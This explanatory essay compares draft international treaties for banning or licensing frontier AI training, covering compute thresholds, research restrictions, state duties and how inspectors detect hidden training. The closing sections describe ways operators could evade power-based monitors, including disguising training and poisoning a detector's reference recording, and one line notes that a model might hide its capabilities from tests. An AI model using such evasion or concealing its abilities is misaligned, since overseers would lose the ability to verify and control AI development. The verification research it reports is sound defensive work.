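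Test results would often be inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of models as an immature science, and they quote the British institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. If developers had to prove their models safe, the treaty could come close to a ban on everything above the threshold. Requiring the institutes to prove a model unsafe would instead give them a right to object, and the model would go ahead unless its faults were plain enough to find.

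The proposal describes an international network of institutes but sets no voting rule, so it is also unclear who would decide a dispute. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only models developed in its own country, and other countries would then have to accept, for example, an American institute's verdict on an American model. China had no official institute of this kind in early 2025, although other researchers had counted five Chinese organisations that did parts of the work. MIRI's draft avoids this reliance on national institutes by having each of the two rivals send inspectors into the other's data centres, which is a much greater demand on a government.

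### A ban on everyone but one project

Scholefield and colleagues found several drafts that combine the clauses in a third form. These forbid states and companies to train the largest models and reserve that work for a single joint project. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would have a joint laboratory develop all models trained with more than 10²³ operations, with an unconditional ban above 2.5×10²⁵. In a companion paper to their treaty, Miotti and Wasil suggested a multinational consortium for work above 10²⁴ operations. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, however, explicitly rules out an exemption for an international institute.

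William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the voting shares and a treaty text. MacAskill, a philosopher, wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Unlike MIRI's draft and Miotti's, it proposes a project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and eventually superintelligence. By AGI, MacAskill means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The ban on outsiders is meant to give the project a lead, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without losing a race.

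The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states, including China, could pay to join. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, members ban all frontier training outside the project, which is a prohibition clause with one exempt builder. His treaty text is milder. Members could train models above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the threshold for MIRI's ban, if the project approves and can check that the model does not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. This is an approval requirement under which the project would decide on applications from its competitors.

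Under MacAskill's proposal, countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

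Approvals for outside training apparently would not count as major decisions. The treaty text lists the major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and whether a non-member is in good standing, but it doesn't include approvals or changes to the 10²⁷ threshold. A British company would formally apply to an organisation of many states, but the United States would have enough votes to decide the application by itself.

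For major decisions, the summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block a decision. The treaty text requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that rule, the eight smaller founders could not block a decision by themselves, because they have 15% and would need more than a third. At the start, the United States might even be able to pass decisions alone. If only the shares of states count and no new member has bought any, the voting total is 77 points, even with the reserved 10% included. The American share is then 52/77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It would fall below two-thirds only when new member states had bought more than one of the 23 points on sale. MacAskill wants meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions, so he would presumably prefer the rule in his summary.

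Non-members would also have strong reasons to follow the approval requirement. A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train above the threshold without the project's permission and has not attacked a member. It would then receive a share of the profits, be able to buy access to some of the project's models, and get a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude countries not in good standing from AI-related trade.

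Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, adds that MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe. He also doubts one of the main safeguards against an American takeover, a set of switches that would let any founder shut down the project's data centres, because the United States might plausibly refuse to accept them.

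### The Baruch Plan

The idea of an exclusive international builder dates from the first months of nuclear diplomacy. On 14 June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control atomic energy, starting with the supply of uranium and thorium. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security and license all others. National laboratories could run research reactors and make radioactive tracers under licence, but only the Authority could research atomic explosives. Once the controls worked, states would stop making bombs and dispose of those they had.

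The plan prohibited bombs, gave the Authority a monopoly on dangerous work and required approval for everything else. The boundary between the last two is less clear in the text. Baruch's ninth point makes the Authority the only lawful operator of dangerous activities, but his list of punishable violations includes running dangerous projects without a licence or contrary to one, which suggests that others could obtain a licence for them.

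Baruch argued for the monopoly by saying that it would make inspection easier. If nobody else may lawfully do dangerous work, any visible plant outside the Authority is an "unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors do not have to check whether its owner is complying with a permit. The same would hold for a very large data centre outside a joint AI project. This is a good reason to prefer one builder to many licensed ones, but not to prefer one builder to none, since the signal is at least as clear under a complete ban.

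Unlike a complete ban, a monopoly also leaves working plants on some country's territory, where a state could seize them. Baruch estimated that a state that seized one could make a bomb within twelve months, perhaps sooner if it had prepared in secret, whereas a state starting from nothing might need several years. He proposed swift punishment and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. MacAskill's proposal has the same problem with data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Besides the switches, he proposes encrypting the models and dividing them among the founders, so that no host could run them alone.

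The Soviet Union wanted a ban instead. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that June that the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko had proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Baruch had already dismissed this approach in his speech, saying that no one would trust a simple renunciation without effective guarantees. Neither proposal became a treaty. The Soviet government objected to losing its veto and to a schedule that let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. These were objections to the terms of the monopoly more than to control itself. A rival power would probably object to a joint AI project with a 52% American vote on similar grounds.

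### Intelsat

MacAskill models his project, "Intelsat for AGI", on Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites. According to Rein and Frank's *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, Intelsat began with President Kennedy's offer of satellite leadership in 1961, worked under an interim agreement from 1964, and got its final agreement in 1971. It later grew to 114 member countries. MacAskill admires how a small group agreed quickly under American leadership and then let others join.

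Intelsat is a weaker precedent for the ban on outsiders. Under Article XIV of its agreement, which Japan's space agency JAXA reproduces in full, a member had to consult the Assembly of Parties, where all member states sat, before building or using its own satellites for international public telecommunications. It also had to give the Assembly all relevant information. The purpose was to keep the member's satellites technically compatible with Intelsat's and to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly then had six months to respond and could only make recommendations.

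Article XIV of the Intelsat agreement only required members to notify and consult, so a member could still launch after hearing an unfavourable recommendation. Lawyers could argue that the article's wording on economic harm implied a duty to hold back, but it gave the Assembly no power to order a member to do so. In July 1985 the American telecommunications regulator conditionally authorised international satellite systems separate from Intelsat, so even the United States, the leading member, did not treat Intelsat as a permanent monopoly.

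The agreement's purpose explains much of this. Its preamble cites the principle that satellite communication should be available to all nations without discrimination (United Nations, 1981). A competing satellite could cost Intelsat money but could not endanger anyone, so a recommendation was probably a proportionate response. MacAskill's requirement of prior approval is much stricter than the Intelsat rule it is modelled on. Article XIV also exempts satellites that serve only national security. An AI treaty that copied this exemption would not cover military training runs, which rival governments would worry about most.

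The table compares the four AI drafts with the two older texts.

| Draft | What it bans | What needs approval | Who approves | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, post-training above 10²³ | Other runs above 10²²; carve-outs from the ban | US and Chinese inspectors; the technical body for carve-outs, subject to either state's veto | No run above 10²² |
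| Miotti's compute cap, 2023 | Systems above 10²⁴, human-level AI and superintelligence | Nothing internationally; national rules apply from 10²¹ | Each state for itself; a future agency could lift the cap | The ban stays; below it, national law decides |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty by Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Nothing in advance | Continued development above a threshold still to be set | AI safety institutes | Unclear: depends on who bears the burden of proof |
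| Joint project by Forethought, 2026 | In the summary, all frontier training outside the project | In the treaty text, outside training above 10²⁷ | The project, apparently by simple majority, so the US alone | No outside run |
| *The Baruch Plan*, 1946 | Atomic bombs; dangerous atomic work by anyone but the Authority | Other atomic activities | The Authority | No activity without a licence |
| Intelsat agreement, Article XIV, 1971 | Nothing | Nothing; members must consult first | Nobody; the Assembly only recommends | The member may go ahead after consultation |

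## Drawing the line: what is forbidden or must be submitted

Drafters who cannot define superintelligence exactly have to use a substitute, such as the size of a training run, and any substitute will cover some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones.

If a harmless project falls above the line, a ban stops it for as long as the ban lasts, whereas an approval requirement makes the developer apply and wait. Drafters can therefore set a much lower line for approval than for a ban. MIRI, for example, set the line for approval at 10²² operations and the line for a ban at 10²⁴. If a dangerous project falls below the line, neither kind of clause covers it.

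### Banning an outcome

The simplest ban names the thing people fear, such as superintelligence or any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the corporate lawyer Katalina (2025) calls such a definition legally insufficient. She argues that a rule defined by the final harm cannot take effect until the harm has happened, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

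The usual wording bans AI that *could* kill everyone, so a developer breaches it by building such a system, before the system kills anyone. But the accuser has to prove what the system could do, and unless there is a catastrophe, the developer can deny it, perhaps sincerely.

Katalina writes that ordinary law tolerates vague terms because society survives if a court wrongly decides whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. She expects an AI ban to resemble the European Union's AI Act, which stops companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but lets them develop the systems internally. The penalties are mainly fines, which a rich company can treat as a business expense. She compares this to multinationals that stay just inside the tax laws and, she roughly guesses, get away with 80% of what the laws were supposed to prevent. An AI ban that companies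 could avoid to that extent would be useless.

She wants lawmakers to ban measurable precursors instead, and to impose strict liability, which applies regardless of the violator's intent. Her examples include the ability to replicate autonomously and to deceive systematically. She cites the figures in nuclear controls as models: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km.

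Those precise figures guide inspections and export decisions but don't work as bans. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the two weights to plan inspections, and a state may hold far more material under the agency's safeguards. The missile figures come from a group of exporting countries that have agreed to refuse most such sales, though each government decides on its own licences. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons but doesn't define the term. In the nuclear case, a loosely worded ban has worked alongside exact numbers that trigger an inspection or a licence application.

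### Can a vague or very broad ban work?

Several readers of Katalina's post thought she had attacked a weak version of the idea. One pointed out that most proposals he had heard already limit computing power or chips. She conceded that her claim was too broad and said she had been describing how campaigners talk. Another reader replied that a slogan doesn't have to include the legal details. The American ban on assault weapons, for example, had a simple name, but its text listed models, features and magazines of more than ten rounds. Katalina agreed, but said campaigners still need an answer when a lawmaker asks exactly what they want to ban.

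A third reader cited the same gun law to argue against Katalina. He argued that many of the listed features were cosmetic and that the law did not cover more powerful hunting rifles, so its precise lines did little to reduce gun deaths. He proposed that the American and Chinese governments issue a long list of forbidden acts and declare any other route to superintelligence forbidden too. Katalina expects company lawyers to find a way around such wording. He thinks the threat of joint military action would deter companies in a way that fines do not.

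A commenter who works in Tokyo described a milder form of deliberate vagueness. Japan's tax authority punishes companies that violate the spirit of its rules even if they comply with the text. It also publishes answers to companies' questions and honors those answers unless a company exploits them in bad faith. Katalina worries that AI companies would move their most dangerous work to countries with less rigid rules. A treaty adds another difficulty, because Washington and Beijing would each have to accept the other's view of what the spirit of the rules requires. Such discretion is easier to accept under an approval requirement, because the developer learns the authority's opinion before spending the money.

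Other readers preferred to start with a ban that is too broad and narrow it as knowledge improves, because waiting for an accurate definition uses up the time in which a ban could help. One proposed treating every system as AGI unless it verifiably cannot be one, for example because its developer trained it only on protein structures. A critic answered that a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon under the same method. Someone else replied that a few simple exclusions solve that problem, such as ruling out anything that weighs less than a kilogram or was built to a design from 1925.

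These exclusions work because physicists know how much material a bomb needs. Nobody knows the equivalent quantity for AI, so the proposal also exempts any system that a single governing body explicitly approves. This exemption turns the ban into an approval requirement with a very low threshold and a short list of projects that don't need approval.

### Testing what a system can do

A line based on what an AI can do would match its danger more closely than one based on computing power. MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that a line based on capabilities would be preferable, but that no one can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training it.

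Banning models by capability has a serious problem, because developers need to know before training whether a model would be forbidden, but they can only test its capabilities later. Suppose a treaty forbids any model that can copy itself to other computers without help. A company that trains a model in good faith may then discover that it has broken the treaty, and by then the model exists and someone could steal it. A ban on *releasing* a model that fails the test would be clearer, since the company can run the test first, but it would not prevent accidents inside the company.

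An approval requirement can use the same test more easily, because the developer can return to the approving body at each stage. The developer might train a small model, submit the results, and need new permission before scaling up. A reader of Katalina's post suggested a similar procedure, in which researchers extrapolate from small experiments and proceed only if dangerous capabilities are very unlikely at the larger size. Such a procedure would fail if a capability appeared suddenly between two stages or if a model hid what it could do. The approving body would also need to trust the tests enough to act on them.

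### Counting operations and chips

Developers need to know in advance whether a ban covers a training run. A FLOP threshold makes this possible because they can calculate the run's size before it begins. MIRI's draft argues, in its commentary on Article IV, that numerical limits prevent disputes about the meaning of words, and cites the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Countries can still disagree about whether a limit has been exceeded. In the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded that cap, while many seismologists thought the government was overestimating the size of the explosions. A foreign government without inspectors in a data centre would also have to rely on estimates of a training run's size.

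Companies would also look for ways to lower the count. Chips can perform less precise arithmetic faster, so the draft counts the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't avoid the rules by calling its work something else.

The draft also limits chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task. The parties promise not to move chips between sites to defeat the monitoring. The draft needs all this detail because a company just under a limit is free to continue.

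Under an approval requirement, the number only determines who must apply. The approving body can then consider other factors, such as the training data and the model's purpose. It might quickly approve a model for reading X-rays and refuse a general-purpose model of the same size. A ban based on the number alone treats the two alike, which is why MIRI's draft needs carve-outs. But because the body has discretion, developers and governments will press it to approve models, whereas lobbying can't change a number in a treaty unless someone reopens the text.

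### MIRI's presumption about intent

Article II of MIRI's draft combines an outcome with these inputs. It defines superintelligence as superhuman AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Taken alone, this definition has the weakness Katalina describes. But the article also requires the parties to presume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it violates the limits in Article IV and the technical body has not explicitly authorised it.

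Suppose China accuses an American company of secretly training a model with 5×10²⁴ operations in order to build superintelligence. Without the presumption, China would have to prove that aim, and the company could answer that it only wanted a better search engine. The presumption means China has to prove only the size of the run and that it was unauthorised, whatever the company planned to build.

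The article says that the aim "shall be assumed" and provides no way to rebut the assumption. Read literally, the rule comes close to the strict liability that Katalina wants. It is tougher than ControlAI's British bill, which would require a prosecutor to prove intent or recklessness. It is also harsh on a hospital that trains a cancer model with 2×10²⁴ operations without a carve-out, since the other parties must treat the hospital as if it were trying to build superintelligence. Negotiators could let the accused rebut the presumption, but then companies would prepare innocent explanations in advance.

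The wording is unclear for runs that need approval. If a university trains a model with 2×10²² operations and forgets to report it, it violates Article IV, but whether it violates one of the article's "limits" is debatable. If it does, failing to report the run is enough to trigger the presumption. Negotiators would probably want to confine the presumption to breaches of the ban thresholds, or at least to deliberate concealment. The presumption doesn't apply to runs below 10²² operations. Article I still forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", so an accuser could rely on other evidence, such as internal messages, but would have to prove that the developer was aiming for superintelligence.

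### How a fixed threshold weakens

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year. If algorithms become *r* times as efficient each year, a run of *N* operations *t* years from now will achieve what *N* × *r*ᵗ operations would achieve today. MIRI's draft uses a historical rate of 3. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match a run of 10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7×10²⁵ operations today, which is nearly three times the size at which the House version of the American bill begins to cover a system.

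Several other estimates are close to MIRI's figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites one of about 3 a year, a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, and an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computation needed halves every eight months, a rate of 2.8. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for a rate of ten or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate nearly tenfold. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which puts the rate between 16 and 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. The study behind the older rate of 3 covered 2012 to 2023 and focused on pre-training, a model's first large training run, whereas the newer analysis also includes post-training.

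The table applies these rates to MIRI's thresholds. The last column gives the time until a run of 10²² operations, which a developer does not have to report, matches a run of 10²⁴ today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ operations match after three years | Years until 10²² matches today's 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7×10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 2.0 |
| 16 times | 4.1×10²⁷ | 1.7 |
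| 60 times | 2.2×10²⁹ | 1.1 |

The highest rates may not continue under a treaty. They measure how quickly developers catch up with capabilities that others have already reached, and some of that speed probably comes from learning from the leaders' models. If a ban stopped the leaders, followers would eventually have less to copy. Even so, the difference between 3 and 16 matters to a drafter. At a rate of 3, unreported runs would take about four years to become as capable as the runs negotiators meant to ban, and at 16 they would take less than two.

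The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds to compensate. At a rate of 3, the ban would have to start at 3.7×10²² operations after three years, which is still above the reporting threshold. At a rate of 16, it would have to start at about 2.4×10²⁰, which a single H100 could perform in roughly three days. Inspectors would then have to watch individual chips instead of data centres. An approval requirement has the same problem, since nobody applies for a run below the threshold.

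A training threshold also misses gains from inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models give better answers when they use more of it. The drafters acknowledge that this is an early sign their approach may become less reliable. In August 2026, MIRI published a project on what the trend means for training thresholds.

### Restricting research as well

The drafters conclude that limiting computation is not enough, because better algorithms would continue to raise capabilities. MIRI's draft also warns of sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about 7.2, or around two years of ordinary progress at once. A different approach to AI might need so few chips from the start that neither a FLOP threshold nor a limit on clusters would catch it.

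Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation required. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and their manufacture, and on ways to train superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, is unrestricted. A division of the technical body sorts the restricted work into prohibited research, which the parties must prevent, and controlled research, which they must monitor and make available for review. The article does not state that controlled research needs prior approval. The parties also may not allow anyone to teach or publish prohibited research.

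Defining an outcome is difficult here too, because a researcher often can't tell before trying an idea whether it will "dramatically" reduce computation. The draft lets researchers ask the division where the boundary is, much as companies can question the Japanese tax authority. It also requires each party to set up secure channels for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident. *Article VIII*, a version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence, has a clearer but much broader rule. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that raises capabilities or efficiency, and all research into AI beyond machine learning. This rule would cover a 2% saving in training costs, which the draft's probably wouldn't.

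Data could be another gap. Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured progress may come from better data instead of new algorithms. MIRI's rules could cover new techniques for selecting or generating data, but they might not cover a company that pays experts to write better examples, because that is hardly research.

The drafters say that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but defend these restrictions as necessary. American courts might not allow them. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study, looks for litigation risks in a scheme that combines classifying AI research with approval rules for releasing models. It considers administrative law, the Fourteenth Amendment and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The nearest American precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government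 tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the law.

Past restrictions also give mixed evidence about whether such rules work. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a review of controls on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research, considers them worth studying for AI despite the controversy. MIRI's drafters cite the American export controls that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996, but strong encryption software spread abroad while those controls were in force. The drafters accept that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a rule, not that the rule will work. An AI algorithm can spread as easily as encryption software, and the drafters admit that a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers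 and ordinary computers.

A ban on better training methods could also slow safety research. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Article VIII has no general exemption for safety work, so the division would have to decide whether a method that makes models both safer and more capable is controlled or prohibited.

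## What each clause obliges states to do

A government that joins an AI treaty must not do what the treaty forbids. It may also have to prevent people and companies within its jurisdiction from doing it, and it may have to help prevent it in other countries. How many of these duties a government takes on depends more on the treaty's wording than on whether the clause is a ban or an approval requirement.

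### Three duties in one article

The ban in Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, imposes three duties. Each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence or attempt to do so. It also promises to prohibit and prevent such development within its jurisdiction. Lastly, it "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures by other parties to stop development in states outside the treaty.

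The duty to help abroad is weaker than it looks, because the word "or" lets a party comply by not interfering. If Brazil were a party and the United States pressed a non-party to close a data centre, Brazil would not have to join in. The version of the article on the website If Anyone Builds It uses "shall", the usual treaty word for an obligation, but leaves parties the same choice. The duty still goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-weapon states from assisting, encouraging or inducing others to acquire nuclear weapons.

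A bare approval requirement contains only the duty to abstain, so drafters have to add the other duties. Article IV adds part of the duty to control companies by requiring each party to report medium-sized runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. Each party also agrees not to permit runs above the ban line, but no similar provision covers unapproved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. A government accused of tolerating one could argue that it had no duty to look for it. Its accuser could cite Article I, which forbids parties to permit activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but would then have to show that a medium-sized run does so. A sentence in Article IV forbidding parties to permit unapproved medium-sized runs would settle the matter.

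A duty to help stop projects abroad also takes more drafting under an approval requirement. Parties to a ban want to stop every superintelligence project, while parties to an approval requirement would accept projects the council had approved, so the treaty has to specify whether a non-party can apply for approval. Under MIRI's draft it can't, because Article I reserves internationally supervised AI work for parties.

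### Conduct and result

International lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. A state breaches an obligation of result whenever the required outcome does not occur, but it breaches an obligation of conduct, also called due diligence, only if it does not try hard enough. Suppose a company trains a forbidden model in a disguised warehouse, although its government passed a strict law and inspected data centres regularly. The government has broken the treaty if its duty to prevent such training is one of result, but probably not if it is one of conduct.

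The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained the difference in its 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*. A private company may mine the international seabed only if it has a contract with an international authority and a state sponsor. The sponsor must "ensure" that the company obeys the rules. The judges held that the sponsor must therefore do its utmost to secure compliance but need not guarantee it in every case, and that it is liable only for its own failures.

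A law that nobody enforces would not meet this standard. In a dispute about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice had required vigilant enforcement and monitoring of private operators, and ITLOS quoted that ruling. ITLOS also required states to take more care with riskier activities and to act on plausible signs of danger even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The standard can rise as knowledge improves, so a government could fall below it by keeping its existing practices and ignoring a reliable new way to detect AI training.

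Article I of MIRI's draft contains obligations of both result and conduct. The duty not to train a superintelligence is one of result, so a government that trains one in its own laboratory can't excuse itself by pointing to its efforts to comply. The duty to prohibit is also one of result, since a state either has passed the law or has not. *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the court's 2025 climate opinion, similarly classifies adopting national climate policies as an obligation of result and cooperating to develop cleaner technology as one of conduct.

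The promise to prevent "all such development" is harder to classify. The word "all" suggests an obligation of result, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct. It found that Serbia had breached that duty by not using its influence over Bosnian Serb forces across the border. A tribunal could read Article I the same way.

Supporters of a ban might want an obligation of result, because a single failure could be fatal. But a government that discovered a secret training run on its territory would then have a reason to hide it, since reporting it would mean admitting a breach. Negotiators could avoid this by demanding results only for steps that a government controls. For example, MIRI's draft gives each party 120 days to submit a register of its large chip clusters and requires an update at least every 90 days. The duty to stop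 every developer could remain an obligation of conduct with a very strict standard.

A state might have some duty to prevent harm even if the treaty did not mention one. According to a University of Auckland commentary, the 2025 climate opinion confirmed that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires them to use all means reasonably available to prevent environmental harm, and that the standard for climate change is "stringent". Applying this duty to AI would extend it considerably. The duty also sets no FLOP threshold and creates no approving body, so it could not replace either clause.

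### The work behind each clause

To enforce a ban, a state needs a criminal or regulatory law, a way to detect violations, and officials with the power to enter a building and stop a training run. The law has to reach companies that work in several countries. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, warns that a company could develop AI unlawfully in one country and profit from it in another, because no national regulator can review a company's activities in every country. He therefore wants international penalties and a duty on states to cooperate, and suggests borrowing from the International Criminal Court, which acts only when national authorities are unable or unwilling to. He concedes that governments are unlikely to put AI development under a criminal court.

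Detection starts with finding the chips. MIRI's researchers think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, although their draft requires states to declare any cluster larger than 16. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, reports that Epoch AI, using only public sources, identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and the companies that own 15.7 million of them. Governments can also demand sales records and search premises, but the survey concludes that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the threshold falls.

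A ban on research also obliges states to monitor people. Article IX of MIRI's draft requires each party to assign a national agency to stay in contact with researchers working near the restricted topics and to penalise violations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, a manageable number, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website also suggests monitoring the whereabouts of people who used to work on restricted topics, which many of them would resent.

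An approval requirement needs the same law, detection and shutdown powers as a ban, to deal with runs that nobody approved. Somebody also has to review applications, set conditions, monitor the approved runs and withdraw approval when something goes wrong. In MIRI's draft, the technical body approves a set of small changes in advance, so that a developer does not have to reapply whenever it adjusts a setting. The body can also require tests of the finished model. Inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of the building, and the body logs its staff's access to sensitive data.

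The draft's provisions on revoking approval are less complete. The technical body can pause a training run, possibly indefinitely, until it considers it safe to continue, but Article IV does not specify what happens to the partly trained model. A developer could be barred from training a dangerous model further but still be allowed to keep it. An approval requirement should therefore cover the custody or destruction of such models as well as the revocation of permission.

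### What a detected run proves

Approvals also make it harder to interpret what inspectors find. Suppose inspectors can recognise every large training run, and 22 are under way, 20 with approval and 2 without. If the inspectors have no register of approved runs, each run they detect has a 2 in 22 chance, or 9%, of being unlawful.

Now suppose inspectors have a register but fail to match 5% of the 20 approved runs to their entries, perhaps because a company moved a run to another building. On average, one approved run and both unlawful runs will have no match, so an unmatched run has about a two-in-three chance of being unlawful. Under a full ban there are no approved runs, so every large run that inspectors detect is a breach.

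More generally, let *u* be the number of unlawful runs, *a* the number of approved runs, *m* the share of approved runs that inspectors fail to match, and *f* the number of false alarms, in which they mistake other work for training. The probability that an unexplained alarm points to an unlawful run is

*u* / (*u* + *ma* + *f*).

Without a register, *m* is 1, and under a full ban, *a* is 0. The calculation so far has assumed that *f* is 0, which favours the ban. The table relaxes that assumption.

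| | No false alarms | 1 false alarm | 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without a register | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Approval with a register | 67% | 50% | 15% |
| Full ban | 100% | 67% | 17% |

With ten false alarms, the evidence is hardly clearer under a ban than under an approval requirement with a decent register, because most of the confusion comes from the detector. A ban makes the evidence much clearer only if inspectors can reliably tell training from other work.

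The result also depends on how many runs the body approves. If it approves 200 runs instead of 20, a 5% failure rate leaves ten unmatched instead of one, and the probability falls from 67% to 17%. The register's failure rate would have to drop to 0.5% to bring the probability back to 67%.

The calculation also assumes that unlawful runs are no harder to find than approved ones, though their developers would try to hide them. If inspectors found only one of the two unlawful runs, an unmatched run would have a 50% chance of being unlawful. Another assumption is that no unlawful run matches an entry in the register. But a company with approval for 5×10²³ operations could continue to 3×10²⁴, and the run would then look lawful unless inspectors also checked its size.

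A 67% probability is a good reason to question a company but poor grounds for punishing it. A company with a missing entry can clear up the error in a day by showing its approval. The register therefore mainly reduces the number of investigations inspectors need. If they investigated the 22 runs in random order, they would need about 15 investigations on average to find both violations. If they investigated only the three unmatched runs, they would need fewer than three on average.

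### How well inspectors can recognise training

Recent studies look for signs of AI training in chips' electricity use. During training, many chips compute together and then exchange results, usually about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions produces a less regular pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside a data centre could detect this rhythm. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator hid nothing, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. They also tested eight ways of hiding training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, concealing up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of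 0.1%. In small experiments, operators who hid their training needed 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, watching 1,000 innocent data centres for a day would produce one false alarm on average (middle column of the table). *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so 1,000 is a realistic number. But the false alarms would add up over a month. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and they warn that other machines with a regular cycle can look like training.

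Measurements on single chips are more precise. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. When they disguised training as inference in four ways, an improved detector caught at least 99% of it for three of them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that the chips already produce, which is cheaper, but the operator controls those readings and could fake them.

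*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) comes closest to testing a register. Its detector learns the electrical pattern of the operator's declared work, rather than that of forbidden training, and flags everything else. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the observations that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds.

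The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too little data for a reliable rate, but at that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which should occur during a large training run. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so nobody knows yet how well this would work.

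Kimpson's experiments also show how an operator could corrupt the register. If the inspectors' recording leaves out some of the declared work, the detector raises alarms almost constantly, so the inspectors notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to accept training. In one test, 90 seconds of training mixed into about 28 minutes of reference data completely hid a later run, and the detector raised no alarm on declared work. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording as closely as the training.

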